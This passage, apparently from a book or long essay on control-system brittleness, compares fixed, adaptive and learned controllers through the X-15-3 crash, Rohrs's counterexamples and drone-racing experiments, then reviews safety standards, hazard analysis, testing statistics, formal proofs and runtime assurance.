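The crew that saved the faulty 737 MAX on the evening before the Lion Air crash changed how they flew it once its behaviour changed. Some controllers can also change their behaviour. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains in operation. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated experience instead of from rules and formulas that engineers wrote. The argument for using them runs as follows:

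1. Nobody can list every situation, so fixed rules will always miss some.
2. A fixed gain suits one model of the machine, but real machines differ from their models and change over time.
3. A controller that adapts or learns copes with more situations.
4. Such controllers should therefore replace fixed ones.

The claim about rules is true because of the qualification problem. The claim about gains is too strong, because a fixed gain tolerates any change in the machine that stays within its stability margins. Whether adaptive and learned controllers should replace fixed ones depends on which situations they handle, because a controller that handles some new situations but fails in some old ones is not simply less brittle.

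### How adaptive control works

Adaptive control grew out of work on aircraft autopilots in the 1950s, because a fixed gain could limit a fast aircraft to a small part of its range of speeds and altitudes. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early method, the MIT rule of 1958, which moves a controller's setting in whichever direction reduces the error between the machine's actual and desired output. The rule can cause instability if the adjustment lags too far behind the measurement, so researchers began to design adaptation laws together with proofs of stability.

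A simple adaptation law for the numerical model lets the gain grow for as long as there is any deviation:

x′ = ax + bu, with u = −kx and k′ = x².

Suppose the deviation is 1, the gain is 4 and the control power b drops from 1 to 0.4. With a fixed gain, the deviation grows to 7.4 in five seconds. With the adaptation law, it peaks at 1.18 and then decays, while the gain settles at about 6.9.

The proof of stability is short. Choose any number K large enough to make a − bK negative, and define

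V = ½x² + ½b(k − K)².

The rate of change of V is

V′ = (a − bk)x² + b(k − K)x² = (a − bK)x²,

which is never positive. V therefore cannot grow, so neither the deviation nor the gain can run away. This holds for every value of a and every positive b, and the controller needs to know neither. No fixed gain can match that. But the proof assumes a perfect sensor and an actuator that responds instantly and without limit.

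### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system called the MH-96, which kept the gains as high as possible. It checked its own commands for oscillations at about half a hertz, raising the gain when the oscillations were weak and lowering it when they were strong. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry, according to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*.

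Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The aircraft drops from its B-52 carrier |
| 10:31:07 | At about 27 kilometres, the motor of an experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which the nose starts drifting to the right |
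| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts swinging the control surfaces from limit to limit at their top speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams died in the crash. The arcing came from an off-the-shelf motor with a high-voltage component. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, so engineers assumed it was safe in all conditions (NASA, 2015).

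Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from the oscillating control surfaces. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he took manual control of the thrusters, but apparently forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. Barshi and colleagues also blame a cockpit instrument with two modes, and ground control's failure to warn Adams. A ground controller told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

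Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which adds corrections to a fixed baseline law and whose stability proof allows for saturated actuators. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed its flight.

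Dydek and colleagues conclude that the modern controller would have made all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safe, but their evidence does not support such a broad claim. They simulated a single lasting fault that they chose themselves, whereas the real electrical disturbance ended 44 seconds before the control surfaces began to oscillate. They also tuned the baseline law at ten points along the planned flight path, but the real aircraft was far from that path after its spin. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same researchers wrote more cautiously about how the controller "might have led to" the crash.

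Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) noted in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that the accident was the only one to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. A single accident with several causes can't show that adaptive control is more dangerous than fixed control. The two X-15s with pilot-selected gains made 134 of the programme's 199 flights, so the aircraft could fly without adaptation.

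### Rohrs's counterexamples

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proofs for several newer adaptation laws, but these relied on knowing the plant's structure. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the controllers could become unstable when that knowledge was slightly wrong.

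Their simulated plant responded to commands over about a second. They added a well-damped component, roughly 15 times as fast, that the design model left out. The feedback gain started at 0.65, and a standard stability calculation shows that any fixed gain up to about 17 would keep this plant stable. The adaptation law could still make the plant unstable in two ways.

One cause of instability in the adaptive controller was a command that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 hertz. At that frequency the loop's response lagged by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforced the error. The adaptation law multiplied the error by a signal of the same frequency and added up the results, which increased the gain and the oscillation until the loop became unstable. A command at 8 radians per second, where the lag was smaller, caused no instability.

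The other was a small, persistent disturbance of any frequency. In one run, the plant's output appeared to settle into a steady ripple while the gain kept drifting, until the loop suddenly became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delayed the instability, and the delay was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size.

The same drift occurs in the numerical model. Suppose sensor noise keeps the average squared deviation at 0.01, so the gain grows by 0.01 per second. If the loop has a delay of 0.1 seconds, it becomes unstable at a gain of about 14. Starting from 4, the gain reaches 14 in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the noise is half as large, this takes over an hour. A fixed gain of 4 would stay stable under either level of noise. As with the Patriot's clock, a short test would not reveal the drift.

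Neither controller is more robust in every respect. The adaptive one tolerates a 60 per cent loss of control power that makes the fixed one fail, but it eventually fails under noise that the fixed one tolerates.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing adaptation laws "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Other researchers responded by changing the laws. One change was to add a projection algorithm, which keeps the adjustable settings within bounds the designer chooses. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that, with this algorithm, all signals stay bounded for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's example.

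Bounds bring back an assumption about the plant, because the designer has to know where to put them. If the gain in the numerical model can't exceed 10, it stays safely below 14, and the controller can survive any loss of control power smaller than 80 per cent. A fixed gain of 10 would survive the same losses, but the adaptive controller can use a lower gain the rest of the time and so tolerate longer delays. This advantage is greater for an aircraft like the X-15, whose control surfaces are far weaker in thin air than dense air.

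Another remedy is to vary the commands enough to reveal the plant's parameters, a condition called persistent excitation. But a drone that had to vary its thrust to estimate its weight would hold its height less steadily. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes this conflict but adds that many adaptive controllers track their targets well without persistent excitation.

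NASA designed an adaptive component to supplement a fixed-gain controller for its Space Launch System rocket. It strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and weakens it when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories like the rocket's.

### Learned and conventional controllers in a drone race

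In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a neural network trained this way with two conventional controllers on a drone racing course. Both used model predictive control, which uses a model of the drone to repeatedly calculate the best commands for the next few moments. One followed a precomputed trajectory with a set time for each point, while the other followed a path and chose its own timing.

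All three relied on the same simple model of the drone. The researchers tested them in simulation from 50 random starting positions, first with that model and then with more realistic aerodynamics, and finally on a real drone. The table gives the share of successful runs and the average lap time.

| Test | Timed trajectory | Path with free timing | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
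| Realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The learned controller was slightly slower on the simple model but tolerated errors in the model far better. To find out why, Song and colleagues trained another network to follow the timed trajectory. It followed the trajectory less accurately than the conventional controller, and both failed with realistic aerodynamics. A network rewarded for progress towards the next gate succeeded, even when the researchers did not vary the drone's properties during training. The learned controller's advantage therefore came mainly from its goal. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust and leaves none for corrections, so a drone that falls behind can't catch up. A drone that only has to get through the gates can take a different path.

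The conventional methods were also reliable when engineers gave up some speed. In earlier work, limiting the thrust let a drone follow its trajectory with 100 per cent success at 6.12 seconds a lap. The learned controller was 13 per cent faster but failed in 15 per cent of its runs on the real drone. A racing team might accept that failure rate, but a parcel delivery company would not.

On a more powerful drone, the learned controller completed all 15 laps, including some with an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply. Even if the laps were independent, 15 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent. A motion-capture system gave the controller nearly perfect position data, so the experiment tested how it handled errors in the plant model but not in the sensors.

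Later evidence from racing also favors learning. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on safety systems for self-driving cars, reviews work on vehicles at the limit of their grip and finds that reinforcement learning has overtaken model predictive control there. It cites a learned driver with superhuman lap times in the Gran Turismo racing simulator, and Swift, a drone that beat champion human pilots using only its onboard sensors, which shows that learned racing does not depend on motion capture. Neither result measures how often a learned controller fails in ordinary traffic. Song and colleagues also credit reinforcement learning with exceptional results in four-legged robots on difficult terrain, but they do not compare failure rates.

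### Cummings on brittleness and the replies

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, argues in *Rethinking the maturity of artificial intelligence in safety-critical settings* that machine learning is itself brittle. She calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot generalise or adapt beyond a narrow set of assumptions. One example is a vision program that fails to detect lane markings when snow partly covers them. In one experiment, four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a program classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In another, changing a single pixel made a program mislabel an image.

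Cummings's explanation is that these programs reason only from the bottom up, by combining details into patterns. People also reason from the top down, using what they expect to fill in what they cannot see. Cummings divides driving into four levels with increasing uncertainty:

- Skill, such as staying in a lane.
- Rules, such as stopping at a stop sign.
- Knowledge, such as recognising a sign behind a branch.
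- Expertise, such as deciding what to do when signs conflict.

According to Cummings, machine learning does well at the level of skill if the sensors are reliable, but it lacks the top-down reasoning that the higher levels need. The drone results are consistent with this, because flying through known gates with near-perfect position data takes great skill but involves little uncertainty about the surroundings.

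Some of the examples support the argument better than others. The stickers and the single pixel closely fit the definition of brittleness, since a tiny change causes an abrupt error, but researchers deliberately searched for those changes, which may rarely occur by chance. A driverless shuttle was involved in a crash when a lorry slowly reversed towards it. Cummings says that the shuttle had no rules for this situation and could not reverse, so the crash illustrates missing rules at least as much as faulty learning. The driving examples date from 2019 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current vision software.

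Cummings reports that developers often reply that the program just needs more examples. She doubts that this is practical, because every new sensor or condition can require more data. Song and colleagues used an easier method, domain randomisation, which varies properties such as drag and thrust during simulated training. This prepares a controller for combinations that nobody has recorded, but an engineer still has to choose which properties to vary, so the qualification problem applies to training as well as to rules.

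Large-scale operation is stronger evidence against Cummings's pessimism. Waymo's cars, which probably rely partly on learned components, have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers by the company's count. The cars still failed repeatedly at flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, as Cummings's account would predict. The comparison with human drivers also can't show whether the learned parts or the written rules account for the difference.

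### Which departures each type tolerates

The drone's network stopped learning when training ended, so its settings in flight were as fixed as the gain of a linear law, although they produced much more varied behaviour. Drift that begins after training can therefore make a learned controller fail too.

| Controller | Tolerates | Can fail because of |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Situations on the list | Situations missing from it |
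| Fixed linear law | Plant changes within its stability margins, and steady noise | Larger plant changes |
| Adaptive law | Large changes in the parameters it adjusts | Unmodelled fast dynamics, or lasting noise if nothing limits its gains |
| Learned controller | Variations similar to those in its training | Conditions the training left out, or inputs chosen by an attacker |

Adaptation and training on varied models help most when an assumption about the plant is false. They protect much less against a false sensor reading. Even with perfectly adjusted gains, the Amazon drones would have stopped their motors in response to a false landing signal.

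Learned controllers are also harder to inspect. Engineers can calculate the margins of a linear law, and conventional racing controllers plan a path that a person can check before the drone flies it. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's review of the X-15 accident, said that a mathematical technique from the early twentieth century explained even the MH-96's oscillation, and that designers relying only on simulation might have missed it. Developers usually have no such simple calculation for a neural network, so they depend more on simulation.

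The comparisons do not justify replacing every fixed controller. Song and colleagues did not test a simple linear controller or a rule-based one, and drone racing rewards speed above all. A useful trial for delivery drones would test fixed, adaptive and learned controllers with the same shifted parcels, worn motors and false altitude readings, and would permit slow flight.

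## Design and testing standards

Testing different controllers with the same shifted parcels and false altitude readings requires agreement on what to test and what counts as a pass, and technical standards provide part of that agreement. They list the analyses, reviews and tests that developers should carry out, and regulators or customers often accept a system because its developers followed the relevant standard. How well a standard protects against brittleness depends on what it requires developers to do about their assumptions.

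| Standard | Covers | Edition in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | 2011 |
| ARP4754B | Aircraft and their systems as a whole | 2023 |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicle hazards without any malfunction | 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Products that operate without human supervision | 2023 |
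| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design of autonomous systems | 2024 |

Three of these standards are under revision. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC has added requirements on common-cause failures and rewritten the annex on "proven in use" evidence, the kind that Ariane 5's engineers drew from Ariane 4's flights. The draft third edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), went to a 12-week vote on 14 October. The next edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was still a working draft in July.

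### Aircraft: correct software and safe requirements

DO-178C and its predecessor have been the main route to approval for airliner software for about three decades. Regulators recognised DO-178C in 2013 (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). The standard's objectives concern whether software meets its requirements. For the delivery drone, developers following DO-178C would have to show that the program stops the motors after the switch has been pressed for 300 milliseconds and at no other time, but not that a parcel can't press the switch.

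A research report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. The argument is that the software is safe because it is correct, which is valid only if the requirements already include everything needed for safety. If the requirements omit a known hazard, developers can follow the guidance and correctly implement bad requirements. When developers add a requirement of their own, they must report it to a separate safety assessment, which also determines how dangerous a failure would be and therefore how strict the software checks must be. But no objective in DO-178C directly requires evidence that the requirements are complete.

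SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers much of the missing work. It recommends both validation, checking that the requirements are right, and verification, checking that the design meets them. In Jackson's terms, engineers using DO-178C compare the program with the specification S, while those using ARP4754B have to examine the requirement R and the environment assumptions E. The 737 MAX shows why examining R and E matters. Its MCAS software failed because of false assumptions about one sensor and about pilots, not a coding error.

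Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* reports that most active civil programmes still use the earlier edition, ARP4754A, and that the FAA's advisory circular still recognises it. Jama Software sells tools for managing requirements.

### Cars: malfunctions and hazards without them

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and ISO 26262 covers those in cars. Both deal with functional safety, which for cars means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. Developers following ISO 26262 identify the hazards that a malfunction could cause, set safety goals, and work to avoid or control faults in hardware and software. The new draft of ISO 26262 still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is broken.

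ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the current ISO 21448, fills part of this gap. It notes that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe, although a system without faults can still misperceive its surroundings or respond badly to an unusual input. Exponent found no contributing fault in the Cruise car that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, so the dragging is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 addresses. The standard also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, so a developer could use it to examine the remote assistance queue that left Waymo's cars waiting at dark traffic lights.

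Of these standards, ISO 21448 deals most directly with brittleness. Developers following it look for triggering conditions, such as weather or road layouts, that expose a weakness in the system. They evaluate known hazardous scenarios, then estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. They can respond by changing the system or restricting where it operates, and they monitor incidents after release. They must still decide which scenarios to look for and how much remaining risk is acceptable. Cybersecurity threats fall under another standard, so deliberately faked satellite signals need a separate analysis.

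### Safety cases and fail-safe design

Under UL 4600, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) contrasts this approach with the organisation's traditional safety standards.

A safety case for a drone might include the claim that its motors never stop in flight. The argument could be that the program stops the motors only when two sensors agree that the drone has landed, and the evidence could be tests of both sensors. A reviewer can challenge this argument by asking whether rain or dust could make both sensors give false readings at once. A checklist that only required two sensors would not prompt that question.

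UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case should consider, but UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and UL expects design teams to add items of their own. The qualification problem therefore remains, and the design team is now responsible for it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), a conference paper from the car industry, also describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated cars and presents UL 4600 as a complement.

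IEEE 7009 sets out ways to measure, test and certify how well an autonomous system fails safely. No general standard can specify the safe emergency action for every situation. For example, a robotaxi can usually stop safely at the roadside, but pulling over is dangerous if a person is underneath it.

### Recording assumptions and connecting components

Developers can check an assumption only if somebody has written it down. A useful record also says when the assumption would become false and who has to act. The hover throttle in the drone's landing rule could have this record:

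| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The drone hovers at 45 to 55 per cent throttle |
| Used by | The thrust test for ground contact |
| Evidence | Hover tests with a one-kilogram parcel |
| False if | Batteries or propellers change, or the drone releases its parcel |
| Check in use | Compare the average hover throttle with the limits on every flight |
| Responsible | The maintenance manager |

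Filling in the fourth row shows that the assumption is false for half of each trip, because the drone releases its parcel on every delivery and then hovers at 35 per cent throttle. The designer can use two settings or have the program measure the hover throttle in flight. The record also gives the operator a declared limit, which is more useful than an unexplained number in the code.

Contracts specify the connections between components. Each contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it provides. For example, a lidar's contract might guarantee an altitude within half a metre of the truth in dry air, while the landing rule's contract requires an altitude within one metre in all permitted weather. If the operator permits flights in light rain, each contract looks reasonable alone, but comparing them before flight shows that the landing rule has no guaranteed altitude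 accuracy in light rain.

If a software update changes the guarantee in the lidar's contract to "within five metres in light rain", a tool can flag every component that relied on the old figure. Such a contract could have stated Ariane 5's unwritten limit on horizontal velocity. But someone still has to test the lidar in rain to find out whether it meets its guarantee.

### STPA: working backwards from a dangerous command

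Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. Because it doesn't start from a broken part, as traditional hazard analysis often does, it can find dangers that arise while every part works properly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the current ISO 21448, included an annex on applying STPA to automated vehicles.

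For the drone's landing rule, the analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses and hazards. The losses are an injured person and a wrecked drone. One hazard is that the motors stop in the air, and another is that the propellers keep turning while someone reaches for the parcel.
2. Draw the control loop. The landing rule commands the motors and receives readings from the altimeter and leg switch. The drawing also includes the operator who enters the hover setting and the developers who update the altimeter's software.
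3. List the ways in which the "stop motors" command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could bring each of them about.

The third step uses four fixed categories.

| How the command can go wrong | Unsafe example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The drone has landed, and a customer reaches towards moving propellers |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The drone is 20 metres up |
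| It comes too early or too late | One leg has touched a slope and the others are still in the air |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The drone bounces back into the air with its motors still off |

In the fourth step, the analysts ask why the program might classify a drone 20 metres up as landed. A parcel could hold the switch closed, rain could cause a false lidar reading, or the program could have stored an earlier false signal. An update could also have made the altimeter less reliable without anyone telling the landing rule's developers. Each answer leads to a design constraint. For example, the program must clear stored contact signals when the drone is above a certain height, and a change to the altimeter must trigger new tests of the landing rule.

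The categories make it hard to overlook a type of unsafe command, but the fourth step has no clear stopping point. A team that has never seen a parcel swing may not think of it. Including couriers and mechanics in the analysis probably helps more than drawing the control loop in greater detail.

### Testing the whole loop

Analysis can't reveal everything, so the standards also call for tests. In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded measurements to the controller and examine its commands. In a closed-loop test, the commands move a real or simulated machine, and its movement produces the next measurements. An oscillation like the Delta III's can build up only in a closed-loop test, because each correction has to affect the next.

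ISO 21448 gives three examples of in-the-loop simulation testing, which use a model of the controller, its actual software or its actual hardware. Real equipment takes longer to set up but includes behaviour that a model may leave out, as the missing tests on Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander showed. Even with real equipment, the simulated surroundings can be wrong, for example if a tester leaves out rain in the belief that it doesn't affect lidar.

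### Invalid inputs and automated search

Engineers can find some of the failures they didn't foresee by feeding a system inputs that should never occur. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes how a group at Carnegie Mellon University used a method called ASTAA to test robots this way. A test program altered some of the messages between a robot's components and left others normal. It chose the altered values by data type, such as infinity for a decimal number. A monitor checked for crashes and broken safety rules.

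The tests found programs that mishandled infinite values, accepted out-of-date data or failed when the clock jumped backwards. One robot arm received infinity as a joint angle and began to windmill dangerously.

A small error in a landing rule can stop the motors in flight. Computers use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. The rules "if the altitude is above one metre, keep the motors running; otherwise stop them" and "if the altitude is one metre or less, stop the motors; otherwise keep them running" do the same thing for every ordinary number. But if the altitude is NaN in flight, the first rule stops the motors and the second keeps them running.

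Testing one component is fast, but an input that crashes it may never reach it in the complete robot. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues developed RIOT, a tool that finds which component failures can be caused by inputs from outside the system. RIOT first makes a component fail and works out a general rule for the inputs responsible. It then looks for external inputs that affect those component inputs and searches for a combination that triggers the failure.

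On a small rover called Husky, the path-planning component crashed when the product of two map coordinates was negative or very large. RIOT traced this to destinations in a narrow strip at the bottom of the map. These destinations were valid, so a test that used only strange values would have missed them. Katz and colleagues calculated that random testing would need about 60,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of hitting the strip. However, they had modified the rover's software to use an otherwise unused interface, and outside inputs could not trigger the crash in the original version, so the example doesn't show that customers' rovers were in danger.

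Language models have since made it possible to search for logic flaws as well as crashes. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that read autopilot code, suggest possible flaws, write simulator tests and examine the flight logs. The agents found 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, and the researchers confirmed them by hand.

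One flaw in PX4 involved the home altitude, which the program uses to calculate the height of each waypoint. Suppose home is at 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres higher, so the drone flies to 150 metres. If the operator corrects the home altitude to 110 metres during the flight, the drone keeps flying to 150, but the test for arrival now uses 160. The drone never registers that it has arrived and circles the waypoint indefinitely. Because nothing crashes, ASTAA's monitor would detect the flaw only if it had a rule about arrival.

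The agents needed help to find such flaws. In a preliminary trial, GPT-5.4 recognised the home-altitude problem in all three attempts when given only the relevant code, but none of the four models tested found it in the full source files. Liang and colleagues therefore had a conventional program trace each command through the autopilot and pass the agents only the code that command affected. Their count of 105 shows that widely used autopilots still contain many undiscovered flaws, but not how often these cause accidents.

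### Expanding the operating envelope step by step

Test pilots usually work up to a new aircraft's top speed in small steps, comparing the measurements with the prediction after each step and continuing only if the two agree. The numerical model shows why this works for linear control laws. As control power falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the closed-loop rate rises steadily from −2.0 to −1.6, −1.2 and −0.8 per second. Testers who stop at 0.7 can already tell that the rate will reach zero, and stability will end, at 0.5.

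Gradually expanding the test conditions gives much less warning when a rule has a threshold, such as the 300 milliseconds in the drone's landing rule. For such rules, testers have to read the threshold from the code and test on both sides of it, preferably in simulation. They also have to vary the right condition. Helios's earlier flights were flawless, but they took place in unusually smooth air.

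### How many hours of testing are enough

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e<sup>−pT</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than p, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

e<sup>−pT</sup> = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. The target for an airliner's most critical systems is one failure in a billion hours, which would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p hours, where p is the target failure rate per hour.

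Operating experience has the same limit. Aircraft running the same software as a China Airlines A330 had completed more than 8.7 million flights before all three of the A330's primary computers failed on landing in Taipei. By the same formula, that record supported at most the claim that the failure rate was below about one in 2.9 million flights.

Fixing each fault as it appears helps much only if the faults are few. Koopman compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen each kind about ten times and may have fixed them all. The other car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises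 from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Nobody knows in advance which car is closer to a real one.

Operating hours logged before a software update or a move to a wetter city count only if engineers can argue that the change doesn't matter. A fleet with monthly updates may therefore never collect three billion relevant hours.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes reasoning from confidence that the software contains no faults. If that confidence is 99 per cent, the chance that the software never fails is at least 99 per cent, however long it runs. This avoids the need for billions of hours of testing, but someone has to justify the 99 per cent. Fault-freeness also depends on where the software is used, so a program that is free of faults on Ariane 4 can cause the loss of an Ariane 5.

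### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof uses logic to show that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas a test covers only one course of events. A computer can check each step of the proof. Developers could prove that the drone's program stops the motors only after 300 milliseconds of contact, and that R follows from E and S. They couldn't prove E, because whether a parcel can press the switch depends on the parcels rather than the program.

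Proofs used to be too laborious for most control software. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models proved 38 per cent of a sample of theorems about a file system. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs that run several tasks at once. The agent also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. The two studies used different theorems, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but proof has become much more practical.

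Control software is harder to verify because a proof has to combine the program's decisions with continuous movement. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) set GPT-5 five such problems in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, including a train with air brakes and the cooling of a nuclear plant. GPT-5 proposed a proof, the program KeYmaera X checked it, and GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong before trying again. KeYmaera X's own automation had solved none of the five, but GPT-5 solved all of them with the summaries, within a budget of 24 dollars each. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling problem alone. In four of the five, the system also worked out for itself which commands were safe.

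The building blocks for machine-checked proofs about control systems are becoming more widely available. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents a library for the proof language Lean that includes the small-gain theorem used in robust control.

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to stating the right theorem. *A Categorical Approach to Four Problems in Control Theory* (2026) notes that "a formal theorem is only as strong as its statement." *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which includes proofs by Claude Opus 5.5, likewise leaves people to check that the theorems express the intended properties.

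One of Kabra and colleagues' own problems shows how a valid proof can be brittle. A forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. It can add animals but not remove them, and it never knows how long it will have to wait before it can add more. In the proof, which assumes perfect counting, the department tops up both species to the exact numbers at which they balance, and the populations then stay constant. If a real department miscounted and added one animal too many, the populations would start to rise and fall, and the proof would no longer cover the next round. If a species' minimum equals its balancing number, which the theorem allows, that species would eventually drop below the minimum.

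Formal proof makes some assumptions explicit. A proof that Ariane 5's number conversion could never overflow would have required a written limit on horizontal velocity, which an engineer could have compared with the new trajectory. Developers can also rerun their proofs after every update to catch code changes that break a proven property, but this doesn't detect changes in operating conditions, such as the weather, that can also break it.

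### Whether following standards reduces accidents

Airliners have an excellent safety record, and their developers follow DO-178C. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, regard this as weak evidence that the standard works. Careful developers might build safe software and also comply with standards, without the standards making the software safe. Several participants in a workshop the two NASA researchers organised thought that the best teams would build acceptably safe systems even without standards. Nobody had properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety, partly because the relevant accidents are so rare. A standard that worked for older aircraft might work less well for more autonomous ones.

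Critics object that standards certify the process instead of the result. *The Use of Formal Methods* agrees that the requirements on software mostly concern how developers produce it, and attributes this partly to the limits of statistical testing. The necessary testing would take 340,000 years, so assessors examine reviews, test coverage and documents instead. DO-178C contains no direct measure of how much the software contributes to safety, or even of whether it is correct.

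The statistical defence is sound within its limits, but assessors can do more than inspect the process and count accidents. They can also examine properties of the finished product, such as a control law's stability margins, the false signals that a landing rule tolerates, or the time a backup has to act before recovery becomes impossible. Although these figures don't give an accident rate, they show how wrong the assumptions can be before the machine fails, and another team can check them.

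Graydon and Holloway also cite some evidence that mistakes in requirements cause more trouble than mistakes in implementing them. If so, standards are strongest on implementation, which is the smaller part of the danger. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 address mistakes in requirements better than DO-178C alone, but they are newer, and nobody has shown that they prevent accidents.

Researchers could get better evidence from a controlled trial, without waiting for crashes. They could give several teams the same drone design with ten false assumptions hidden in it, such as a hover setting for the wrong battery. Half the teams would follow a standard and half would use their usual methods. Researchers would then compare how many false assumptions each group found and how many hours it spent, to see whether the standard improves on what competent engineers already do.

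## Monitoring in operation and switching to a backup controller

A team that found nine of the ten hidden assumptions in such a trial would still release a drone that relies on a false one. Runtime assurance limits the damage. A monitor watches the main controller in operation and switches to a simpler backup controller while the backup can still keep the machine safe. The monitor only has to detect that the machine is approaching an unsafe state, not identify the false assumption.

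### The Simplex architecture

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an arrangement called Simplex, which has these parts:

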